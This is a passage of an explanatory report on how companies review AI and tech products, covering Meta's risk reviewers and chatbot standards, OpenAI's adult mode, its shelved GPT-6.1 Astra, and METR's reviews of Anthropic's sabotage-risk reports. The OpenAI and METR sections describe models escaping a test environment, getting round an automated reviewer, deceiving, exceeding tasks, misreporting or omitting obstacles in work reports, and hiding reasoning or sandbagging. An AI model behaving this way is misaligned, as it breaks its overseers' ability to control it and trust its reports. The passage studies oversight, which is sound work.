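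Smith largely answers the old board's objection by the standards the board set. The board had asked for far better accuracy and equal performance across races before any deployment. It had planned to consider at that point whether the use was acceptable at all, but by 2025 it no longer existed. It is also unclear whether Axon has met the condition on race, since the company told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and camera angle can still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin.

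Friedman, now an outsider, said a pilot was a good idea in principle but that this one lacked transparency and accountability. He called on Axon to publish its evaluations. According to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*, a fault stopped the face matching for a week, and the Edmonton police are expected to report on the trial before taking further action.

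## Internal review teams: Meta and the interview studies

Axon paid its outside ethics board for two full meetings a year. Meta carries out tens of thousands of risk reviews a year, and until 2025 its own employees did nearly all of them. Employees see far more of a company than an outside board can, but they answer to the managers whose plans they may want to oppose.

In 2012 Meta reached an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, over its handling of personal information. According to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025), current and former employees say that the agreement made privacy reviews of products compulsory. Reviewers also asked whether a new feature could harm minors or spread misleading content. Product teams could not release a feature to billions of users until the reviewers approved it, so the reviewers formally had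 a veto, which neither Axon's board nor DeepMind Health's panel had.

The reviewers' mandate mostly concerned implementation. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, gives two examples of what a review can help settle. One is whether a feature needs particular safeguards for sensitive data, and the other is how best to build in tools that let people manage their information. In both examples, he assumes that Meta will launch the feature.

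### The chatbot standards

In August 2025 Reuters obtained an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Staff and contractors used it to decide which behaviour to accept when they built and trained the company's chatbots. Reuters reported in *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards.

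Under these standards, a chatbot could hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and compliment the body of a shirtless eight-year-old, but it could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It could invent a story that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it added that the story was untrue.

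Meta confirmed the document was authentic. After Reuters sent questions, the company removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called those passages erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and conceded that the company had enforced its policies unevenly. Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged, and it declined to release the updated document.

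In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, US Senator Hawley (2025) gave Meta until 19 September to hand over every draft and version of the policies, and said he intended to learn who had approved them. Senator Markey's office complained in a letter that Meta had used the guidelines internally and revised them only because of the Reuters report.

The approvals are damaging to Meta but hard to interpret. They do not show how closely the chief ethicist read the 200 pages, or whether anyone objected to a passage and was overruled. The standards also addressed a narrow question, which chatbot replies were acceptable, so a reviewer could dispute every example without asking whether Meta should offer romantic chatbots to anyone under 18.

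### Objections to the companions themselves

Some of Meta's safety staff had asked that question more than a year earlier. Their emails and messages became public in January 2026 through a lawsuit in which New Mexico's attorney general accuses Meta of failing to protect children from sexual material and propositions. Reuters' *Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors, court filing alleges* (2026) reports that staff objected to building chatbots for companionship, including romantic and sexual interactions.

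Three policy and safety heads at Meta questioned a deployment goal. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to market a product that made romantic companions with under-age personas for adults. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block this, because "it sexualizes minors". Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions. He asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that, and predicted a backlash.

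They seem to have won some restrictions. According to a message from February 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thought the company should block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and stop adults from having romances with under-age characters. But he wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed", presented in terms of choice and non-censorship, according to a summary of a meeting that month. In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, and that the generative AI group's managers had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

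Like the thirty-minute limit on the tutoring chatbot, an off switch for parents looks like an ordinary safeguard. It would also have let parents decide whether their children used the product at all, which may be why it was harder to get than a filter on explicit language.

The state chose these documents to support its case, and Zuckerberg wrote none of them. Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking" and said that even this selection showed Zuckerberg ordering restrictions. If he did, they did not keep out sexualised under-age characters, which the Wall Street Journal found among Meta's chatbots in April 2025. Meta cut off teenagers' access to AI companions, pending a new version, in January 2026, two years after Sinha's message and after press investigations, anger from senators and a lawsuit.

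### What reviewers at other companies report

Interview studies suggest that Meta's reviewers were in a common position. An early study by Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) examined "ethics owners", the employees whom technology companies make responsible for ethics. According to the summary in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), companies sometimes told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of actively looking for harmful biases.

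In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a qualitative study of AI ethics workers, Ali and colleagues found that companies' practices did not match their policies. Ethics workers had little formal authority, so they relied on personal influence and had to act as "ethics entrepreneurs", campaigning inside the company at some personal risk. That risk could be especially high for people from marginalised backgrounds.

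Hadley and colleagues interviewed 17 people between July and September 2023 who worked with AI or data science at companies, public agencies, nonprofits and academic institutions. Thirteen named the tension between responsible AI and profit as an obstacle, more than named any other. The one board at a technology company could not stop a system. The boards that could were all in health care and finance, where regulators had long demanded something similar.

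All this fieldwork is at least three years old, and some things have improved since. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners, published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, a few enthusiasts improvised tests for unfair treatment, often after a public scandal. Those since 2023 describe specialised posts, routine testing and internal oversight boards. In one of these, Vaast (2025) went back to 26 people first interviewed in 2020 and found they thought the industry now took AI ethics more seriously.

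The complaint about priorities has lasted, however. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies often rank responsible AI below other AI development. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) reports the same complaint from practitioners across roles and industries, who describe workplaces that reward speed, scale and measurable performance over sustained ethical reflection. It offers a partly psychological explanation, that deadlines and targets narrow people's moral reasoning until they treat productivity as success.

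### Dependence on product teams

Reviewers usually learn about a product from the people building it. Some of the boards Hadley and colleagues describe read only the documentation, and one examined a system only when its developers requested a review. A product team can limit such a review without hiding anything, by describing the safeguards at length and mentioning the purpose in one line.

According to Deng and colleagues, reviewers also often have to work within schedules and budgets set by the product teams they review, which leaves time only for superficial tests. Senior managers tend to spend their hiring budgets on product development, and the policy and design specialists they do hire for responsible AI often have insecure jobs. One person interviewed by Hadley and colleagues said that responsible-AI teams were often among the first to be fired, because companies measured performance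 by code or efficiency. The harms that reviewers prevent do not show up in either measure.

Reviews can also come too late. Reviewers who question a product's premises when it is nearly finished are asking colleagues to throw away months of work. Studies from 2024 and 2025 are more encouraging on this point, describing many teams that look for possible bias while they are still defining the problem. But looking for bias is narrower than asking whether the problem is worth solving, and companies mostly consult users later, once the product's core features are final.

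Reviewers often have to present their objections as business risks. Deng and colleagues list four arguments that practitioners think could win their leaders' support: that the work need not take much effort, that it protects long-term profit and reputation, that customers want it, and that present or future regulations require it. None of these is an argument that a product is wrong. Clegg made both kinds of argument in his email, asking what Meta wanted to be known for and mentioning the backlash in brackets.

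An objection based on cost no longer holds if the cost turns out to be small. Suppose a reviewer at the tutoring company warns that charging by the minute will bring lawsuits. If the company's lawyers reply that the risk is small, her objection fails, even if her real concern was that the pricing exploits children. She has also conceded that whoever best estimates commercial risk should decide, and that is unlikely to be her. Several studies in Deng and colleagues' review warn that arguments from profit tend to produce superficial compliance, and two propose ways for staff to take their concerns outside the company.

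Legal requirements strengthen an internal reviewer's position, because a manager cannot dismiss them just by showing that a product will make money. Some companies may also need less persuading. Two of Hadley and colleagues' interviewees, from finance and health care, said their organisations would not compromise on these reviews, even expensive ones.

### How far to trust the interviews

Most of this evidence comes from people describing their own jobs. Of the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' review, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers question people while watching them work, and two ran controlled experiments. The interviews are fairly good evidence that reviewers feel overruled and short of time, but they cannot show how often an objection changes a product, or whether products that go through internal review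 do less harm than others.

The choice of interviewees also affects what these studies can show. Hadley and colleagues contacted 35 people, partly through a conference on fairness and accountability, and chose practitioners over leaders. Their account of each board came from one person. An executive who overruled a reviewer might have had a good reason, or might remember the episode differently. Some of the reported growth in awareness could also come from people learning what to tell a researcher. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) asked product managers how comfortable they felt raising concerns with colleagues and supervisors, but a manager may feel comfortable raising concerns that nobody acts on.

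Deng and colleagues are partly industry insiders, since five of the nine work at Microsoft Research. This probably makes their finding about weak company support more credible, if anything. Unlike the interviews, the Meta messages record what staff wrote while the decision was still open, but they come from a single company and an opponent in court selected them.

### What employees can do that outsiders cannot

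Meta's safety staff were arguing about romantic chatbots in January 2024, around the time the company released them. The public did not learn of the internal standards until August 2025. Staff also heard within weeks what the chief executive wanted, whereas DeepMind Health's reviewers could not find out what Alphabet intended. A reviewer with this access can object to a purpose while it is still easy to change.

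Employees can also review a system more than once. Several of Hadley and colleagues' interviewees stressed that a review board should be involved from the planning stage, and some boards look at a system repeatedly as it develops. At one health organisation the process could take more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. An outside auditor who visits once may never see the version that the company releases.

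Much of an employee's influence is informal. She can talk a designer out of a feature before anyone has written a proposal, and neither of them will record the conversation as a successful review. Studies based on formal procedures and frustrated interviewees probably undercount such cases. But informal influence depends heavily on the people in charge. One of Hadley and colleagues' interviewees said, roughly, that you care if your boss cares.

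In exchange for this access, employees generally have to keep quiet outside the company. Sinha and Davis could argue with colleagues, but their arguments became public only because a state attorney general could demand documents.

### Automating the reviews

In 2025 Meta began to remove its reviewers from most decisions. NPR obtained internal documents showing that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an "instant decision" from an AI system, which would list the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team itself would then confirm that it had met those requirements. Staff would still review some projects, including those with new risks, but no longer by default.

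Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that it still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. According to the documents, Meta was also considering automation in more sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Decisions about products and data in the European Union were to stay with its Irish headquarters.

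Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not reward them for prioritising privacy. Meta judges product teams partly by how quickly they launch products. Krieger also said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, was more favourable and thought automation could cut duplicated work, as long as people checked the results.

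That October Meta laid off more than 100 people from its risk organisation, most of whom reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which summarises a New York Times report, adds that executives were reportedly frustrated that the team slowed down products. By March 2026 AI was doing the initial review in most cases. Protti writes that Meta wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default", and that this lets experts concentrate on the newest and most serious problems.

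He may be right about efficiency. Software can compare a proposal with hundreds of data protection laws faster than a person can, and much of the old work was filling in forms. But the new system makes reviewers more dependent on product teams, whose answers now help determine whether a human reviewer sees a project at all. A romantic chatbot for teenagers would presumably still count as novel and go to a person. The change matters more for small, individually low-risk updates, which can gradually give a product a purpose that no reviewer considered.

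## OpenAI: advisers who opposed a product and safety staff who stopped a model

Critics of OpenAI's plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT included outside experts the company had appointed to advise on users' well-being. The plan stalled in March 2026. Six months later, OpenAI held back a new model that had done badly in its safety tests. The advisers had questioned a deployment goal, while the testers had measured a model against a standard the company already accepted.

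### Adult mode and the well-being council

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI introduced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, made up mostly of researchers in psychology, mental health and child development. Press reports give it eight members, though OpenAI's page names only six. The company had consulted many of the members informally that year, and they had helped it decide which parental controls to build first and how to word the alert that tells parents their teenager may be in distress.

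According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the council's members are there to "advise us, pose questions and help define" healthy ways for people of any age to use AI, but "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." OpenAI planned to discuss with them how AI should behave in sensitive situations and which guardrails would help users most. These are largely questions of implementation, but experts asked to help define a healthy interaction with a chatbot may well conclude that some kinds of interaction should not be sold.

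Within hours of the council's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He had not warned his staff, and some were annoyed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The council had held its first formal session the week before.

Altman argued for allowing erotic content on grounds of freedom, saying that he wanted to "treat adult users like adults" and that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". The Journal reported that he also expected erotic content to increase growth and revenue. The product, which became known as "adult mode", would offer erotic text but no erotic images, voice or video. OpenAI first planned to launch it in December 2025 and then in the first quarter of 2026.

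OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, and the members reportedly opposed it unanimously. They warned that users could become unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT emotionally, and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the members that it intended to go ahead despite their concerns.

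### The age checks

Keeping minors out is an implementation problem, because a company could in principle solve it without changing the product's purpose. OpenAI relied on software that estimates a user's age instead of checking everyone's identity documents. At one point the software misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, another summary of the Journal's report. About 100 million minors were using ChatGPT each week, so that error rate would have let roughly 12 million of them into erotic chats. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof.

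The engineers had trained earlier models to avoid sexual content. Their second problem was that models trained on data that included it also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report.

### The objection about dependence

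The council's warning about dependence would apply even if the age checks were perfect, since it concerns the adults OpenAI designed the product for. Some employees similarly worried that users might chat compulsively, drift towards more extreme material, or let the chatbot displace real relationships.

Altman's appeal to freedom is a reasonable reply to people who object to erotica only because they find it indecent. It is a weaker reply to the council, which was worried about harm. It still has some merit, since adults are allowed to drink and gamble even though some become addicted, and it isn't obvious that a company should refuse everyone a product that harms a minority. But the case for letting adults choose only holds if they can stop when they want to. Dependent users may not be able to, and OpenAI would earn money from them.

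Much therefore depends on how many users would become dependent and how badly, which is a factual question. How much dependence a company may accept in return for its other customers' freedom is a value judgement, and neither a council of psychologists nor a chief executive who expects the product to raise revenue has special authority to make it.

### What the delay answered

In early March OpenAI postponed adult mode, saying it wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users and still planned to release the product. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. OpenAI now said it would first carry out "long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments".

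This reason appears to address the objection about dependence but not the one about age checks. Even then, it addresses only the factual part, because research can show how often erotic chats lead to dependence, but OpenAI would still have to decide how much is too much. The company also hadn't ruled out the product. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that the research was to come before a product decision.

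The delay gave OpenAI more time to improve its age checks, but they still seem unreliable. In August 2026 the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that should switch on automatically when its software judges that a user is under 18. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users* reports that the campaign group Common Sense Media tested the software with 982 prompts from accounts registered to adults. The testers mentioned homework and puberty, and sometimes said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their ages but never moved the accounts to the teenage version. OpenAI's software also considers how old an account is and how its owner uses it, so a week of test prompts may not show how well it recognises real teenagers.

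Adult mode had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and ChatGPT's restrictions on erotic content still applied.

The council's contribution to this result is hard to judge. OpenAI carried on after the council's unanimous objection in January. By late March, some investors were asking why the company would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside", and some staff doubted that erotica had anything to do with its mission. OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive.

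The council may have had more influence once its advice leaked. The Journal published the "suicide coach" remark in March, between the two announcements, which probably made the risk to OpenAI's reputation easier for investors to imagine. Axon's ethics board also had more influence in public than in private, but its members chose to resign publicly.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The second decision followed a containment failure. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and tightened its standards for alignment, here meaning how reliably a model does what people intend and stays within what they have authorised.

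OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, describes two of the resulting tests, which the company ran on GPT-6 Astra before releasing it. In one, an automated reviewer blocks an action the model tries to take. The model passes if it stops or looks for a safer alternative, and fails if it retries nearly the same command or exploits a poor configuration to get around the reviewer. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

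The other test used the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation and added security systems as bait, which the model could attack instead of solving its assigned problem. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked them in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra also described a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which a model has to pass before the company's own staff may use it.

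The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had shelved the release. The model had fallen short of the company's standards for safety and alignment, according to a Reuters account of the Journal's story carried in Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always report its actions accurately, and went beyond its assigned tasks without asking for instructions.

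Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it described its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not identify. The model had improved in other ways and was less likely to avoid work.

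The decision hurt OpenAI. It came the day before the company's annual conference for developers, and some users said they would switch to models from its rival Anthropic. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), the journalist Jasper Jackson considers the suspicion that OpenAI was only seeking publicity by making its model sound dangerous. He doubts it, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

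### Why the standard mattered

OpenAI had said publicly four weeks earlier that an AI model should stay within its authorisation, and it had made this a condition of releasing the previous model. Jain's team therefore only had to show that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. Their objection also came with a remedy, which was to train the model further and test it again. OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model, and nobody had asked it to stop selling software that works for long periods with little supervision.

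The council had no comparable standard to cite in January. OpenAI had not agreed on a measure of unhealthy dependence or a level at which it would withdraw a product. If it had promised in 2025 to hold back any chatbot that made more than a stated share of users dependent, the council could have asked to see the figures. Even then, the council would have needed OpenAI to adopt the limit before the company became attached to the product.

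Other factors besides the standard probably helped the testers prevail. They worked inside the company, and the summer's incidents had made everyone more cautious about models that exceed their instructions. The council was in a much weaker position because it was part-time and was advising on a product that the chief executive had personally announced.

A company that sets its own standard can also set it too low. On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on GPT-6 Astra, the model that had passed in September. In simulations, it carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models and invented identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, so the results may not predict what it would do elsewhere. Jackson argues that governments should make such decisions, because every frontier developer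 has a financial reason to release its best model and some of OpenAI's competitors may be less careful. He holds this view even though he thinks OpenAI was right about GPT-6.1.

OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to the accompanying safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had failed. GPT-6.2 may still have been far better than GPT-6.1, but outsiders would need both models' scores and the pass mark to tell whether the model had improved or the standard had dropped.

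Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI later described the shelving of GPT-6.1 as a delay, in a document published on 18 November, saying it needed more time to meet its safety criteria. By then adult mode had been pending for more than a year. The testers had far more power over a release than the council did, but their objection lasted only until OpenAI had a version it considered good enough. An objection to a product's goal is harder to win, but better engineering does not remove it.

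### The Safety and Security Committee

A committee of directors, at least on paper, has the final say on safety at OpenAI, rather than the council or Jain's staff. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In October 2025 it reorganised its commercial business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit controls this corporation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had to be satisfied that the reorganisation did not betray the nonprofit's mission, and each obtained commitments in return for not objecting.

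Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Safety and Security Committee is part of the nonprofit's board. It oversees "safety and security processes and practices" in developing and deploying models, and has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in that area. It can require safeguards and can halt a release even when the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds, whereas Jain's team could cite only the company's standard.

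Other terms protect the committee from commercial pressure:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. They may not consider the financial interests of shareholders.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
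- OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments, including the committee's power to halt releases. These commitments give the committee more protection than DeepMind Health's reviewers had, since OpenAI could not quietly weaken it without breaking an agreement with a public authority. But the California memorandum requires OpenAI only to give notice of a change, not to get the attorney general's consent.

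Kolter testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had formally asked twice for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed models on many other occasions. He said nobody at the company had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the reorganisation, quotes this testimony as an encouraging sign but notes that the public does not know which models were involved or why. The committee's part in shelving GPT-6.1 is also unclear.

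The group doubts that the committee can supervise the company closely. The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that they have their own staff. According to the group, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board in September 2026. OpenAI had promised a second nonprofit-only director by late October. On 9 September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. His appointment fulfils the promise if he stays off the company's board.

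The Hugging Face break-in also showed a limit of the committee's power to halt releases, because the models did the damage during testing, before any release. In late June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity by AI agents to the evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about earlier failures to contain the company's models. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation.

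### Could the committee reject a goal?

The committee could probably stop a product such as adult mode if it treated the product's goal as a safety risk. Emotional dependence and minors' exposure to sexual content are both safety risks in the ordinary sense. OpenAI also promises in the California memorandum to keep reducing risks "to teens and others", although that duty falls on the company as a whole. The committee may halt a system even if it meets the company's thresholds, so OpenAI could not defeat an objection by pointing out that it had no rule against dependence.

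The obstacle is that OpenAI has not publicly defined "safety and security", as Not For Private Gain points out. A narrow reading might cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape human control, but leave the effects of erotic chat to management. The group also wants to know whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The answer would show how broadly the committee reads its mandate, because the contract partly raises the question of whom the company should serve.

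Even a broad reading would not cover every objection to a goal. Suppose a director thought adult mode was safe but felt, as some employees did, that a company with OpenAI's mission should not spend its engineers' time on erotica. The committee would have no obvious ground for a veto, because there would be no risk to reduce. The director would have to take the argument to the full board.

Strategic commitments are harder for a review to question. The nonprofit has a separate Mission and Strategy Committee, and its whole board has the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The mission also favours developing AGI. Delaware's attorney general describes it as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI, so a director who considers only the mission starts by assuming that someone will build AGI and that people should have it. She could still argue that OpenAI is moving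 too fast to be safe.

Christiano's views come close to that argument. He thinks the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that the danger may be very near. Yet he describes the committee's task as overseeing risk management, and says he joined because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it responded well.

OpenAI's charter contains one condition under which the company would change its strategy. If another project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and start helping it. The California memorandum requires the company to publish the charter but does not say who decides when the condition has been met. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by the commitment and to explain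 how it would carry it out.

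## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Since 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has let METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) examine unpublished evidence about its models. METR is an outside nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. At first it checked arguments that Anthropic had written. By the autumn of 2026 it had spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and drawn its own conclusions.

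METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It does accept access to companies' models, and tokens, the units developers use to measure model usage. METR says on its website that it uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and it promises to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove.

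METR has a reason to stay on good terms with developers even though it takes no fee and so has no contract to lose. It can find out little about an unreleased model if the developer refuses to cooperate. The companies also choose their own reviewers, which experts called a concern in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

### Grading Anthropic's argument

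In October 2025 Anthropic published a report by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acting on its own would do something harmful that later contributed to a catastrophe. They presented the report as practice for duties that the company's safety policy might impose in future. They concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

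Anthropic considered nine ways a model might make a later catastrophe more likely, and gave three general reasons to doubt all nine: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

METR's job was to mark this argument. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers broke it into 16 claims and asked three questions about each:

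- Information: had Anthropic presented its evidence clearly, and was anything missing that it could easily have supplied?
- Rigour: did the reasoning support the claim, and was Anthropic as confident as the evidence allowed?
- Agreement: did METR itself believe the claim?

METR rated the information and rigour behind each claim as "sufficient" or as having a "non-critical" or "critical" problem. A non-critical problem was significant, but a critical one was bad enough to make METR reject the report's main conclusion, and METR found none of these. It agreed with 14 of the 16 claims and mostly agreed with the other two, which were that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning and that it lacked stable dangerous goals.

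Separate grades let METR accept a claim and still criticise the case for it. For example, Anthropic had not explained how it decided that certain kinds of sabotage would be too complex for Opus 4. METR marked this as a significant gap in the information, but agreed that the risk was low.

METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about reasoning that a model does not write down. Anthropic relied partly on reading Opus 4's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. METR thought that a model could learn to act on bad goals almost automatically, without ever putting them into words, and that Anthropic's tests might then show nothing unusual. METR considered this unlikely for Opus 4, whose abilities were limited, and agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion.

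### Assumptions that Anthropic had to confirm

To guard against gaps in Anthropic's documents, METR sent the company a list of ten assumptions near the start of the review and asked whether it could confirm each one, with a short explanation. They included these:

- No training had silently reduced the abilities that METR was trying to judge.
- The model had no unusual features, unknown to METR, that would substantially change what it could do.
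- Its chain of thought was not misleadingly clear or innocent, for instance because training had penalised it for writing about deception.
- Nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests at any stage of its training.
- METR had enough access to get nearly the best performance that Anthropic had seen internally.
- METR knew everything else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's abilities could be.

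METR could not publish the answers, so it asked Anthropic to let employees read them and object to anything they knew was wrong. It got permission to interview staff who had not seen the answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched the company's. METR also asked whether there had been any whistleblower complaints about the report, and Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its policy on sabotage risks.

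The checklist exposed one mistake. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. This mattered because a model penalised in training for suspicious-looking reasoning may learn to leave that reasoning out of its chain of thought while still thinking that way. Anthropic appears to have made the error in good faith, but it revised parts of its report only because an outsider asked.

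### Redactions and revisions

Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its report and invited METR, which had read both versions, to comment on its choices. METR judged the redactions by four criteria:

- Scope: what kind of material had Anthropic removed, and how much?
- Justification: were its public reasons for doing so good ones?
- Balance: had it weighed its legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in knowing?
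- Materiality: did any removed passage affect METR's disagreements with the report?

The redactions were fairly small and mostly concerned training methods and the differences between models. METR found them reasonable, but it persuaded Anthropic to describe in general terms some redacted evidence that Opus 4 was not a dramatic advance on an earlier model, because METR's conclusions partly depended on that evidence.

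An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published review listed 3 significant and 9 minor. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems METR raised, although a few of the issues in the published review were new. The fixes improved Anthropic's report but made it a poorer guide to how well Anthropic argues without help. In 2026 METR began to publish two reviews of a report, one of the version it first received and one of the revised version, and told readers to refer to the first review.

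Like Axon's ethics board, METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked the review before publication. It asked for no changes. METR understood that Anthropic was checking for confidential information, not approving the conclusions, but this understanding was informal. METR also did not think its methods at the time would have stopped a developer determined to game the review.

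METR's recommendations all concerned implementation. For example, it wanted Anthropic to keep better records of incidents and to test its monitoring on models deliberately trained to misbehave.

### Weak support for a sound conclusion

Anthropic's next sabotage report, in February 2026, covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) followed in March. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

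METR was mainly worried about Anthropic's tests of whether the model behaved as intended. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and METR thought this could have weakened the results. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers who have to report before a release do not have that kind of evidence.

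METR was harsher in May 2026, when it reviewed the section on automated research and development (R&D) in Anthropic's February Risk Report. The concern is that AI could take over the work of researchers, including those who build AI. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe in this way. METR found that the section did not adequately support this conclusion.

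Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of employees who used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

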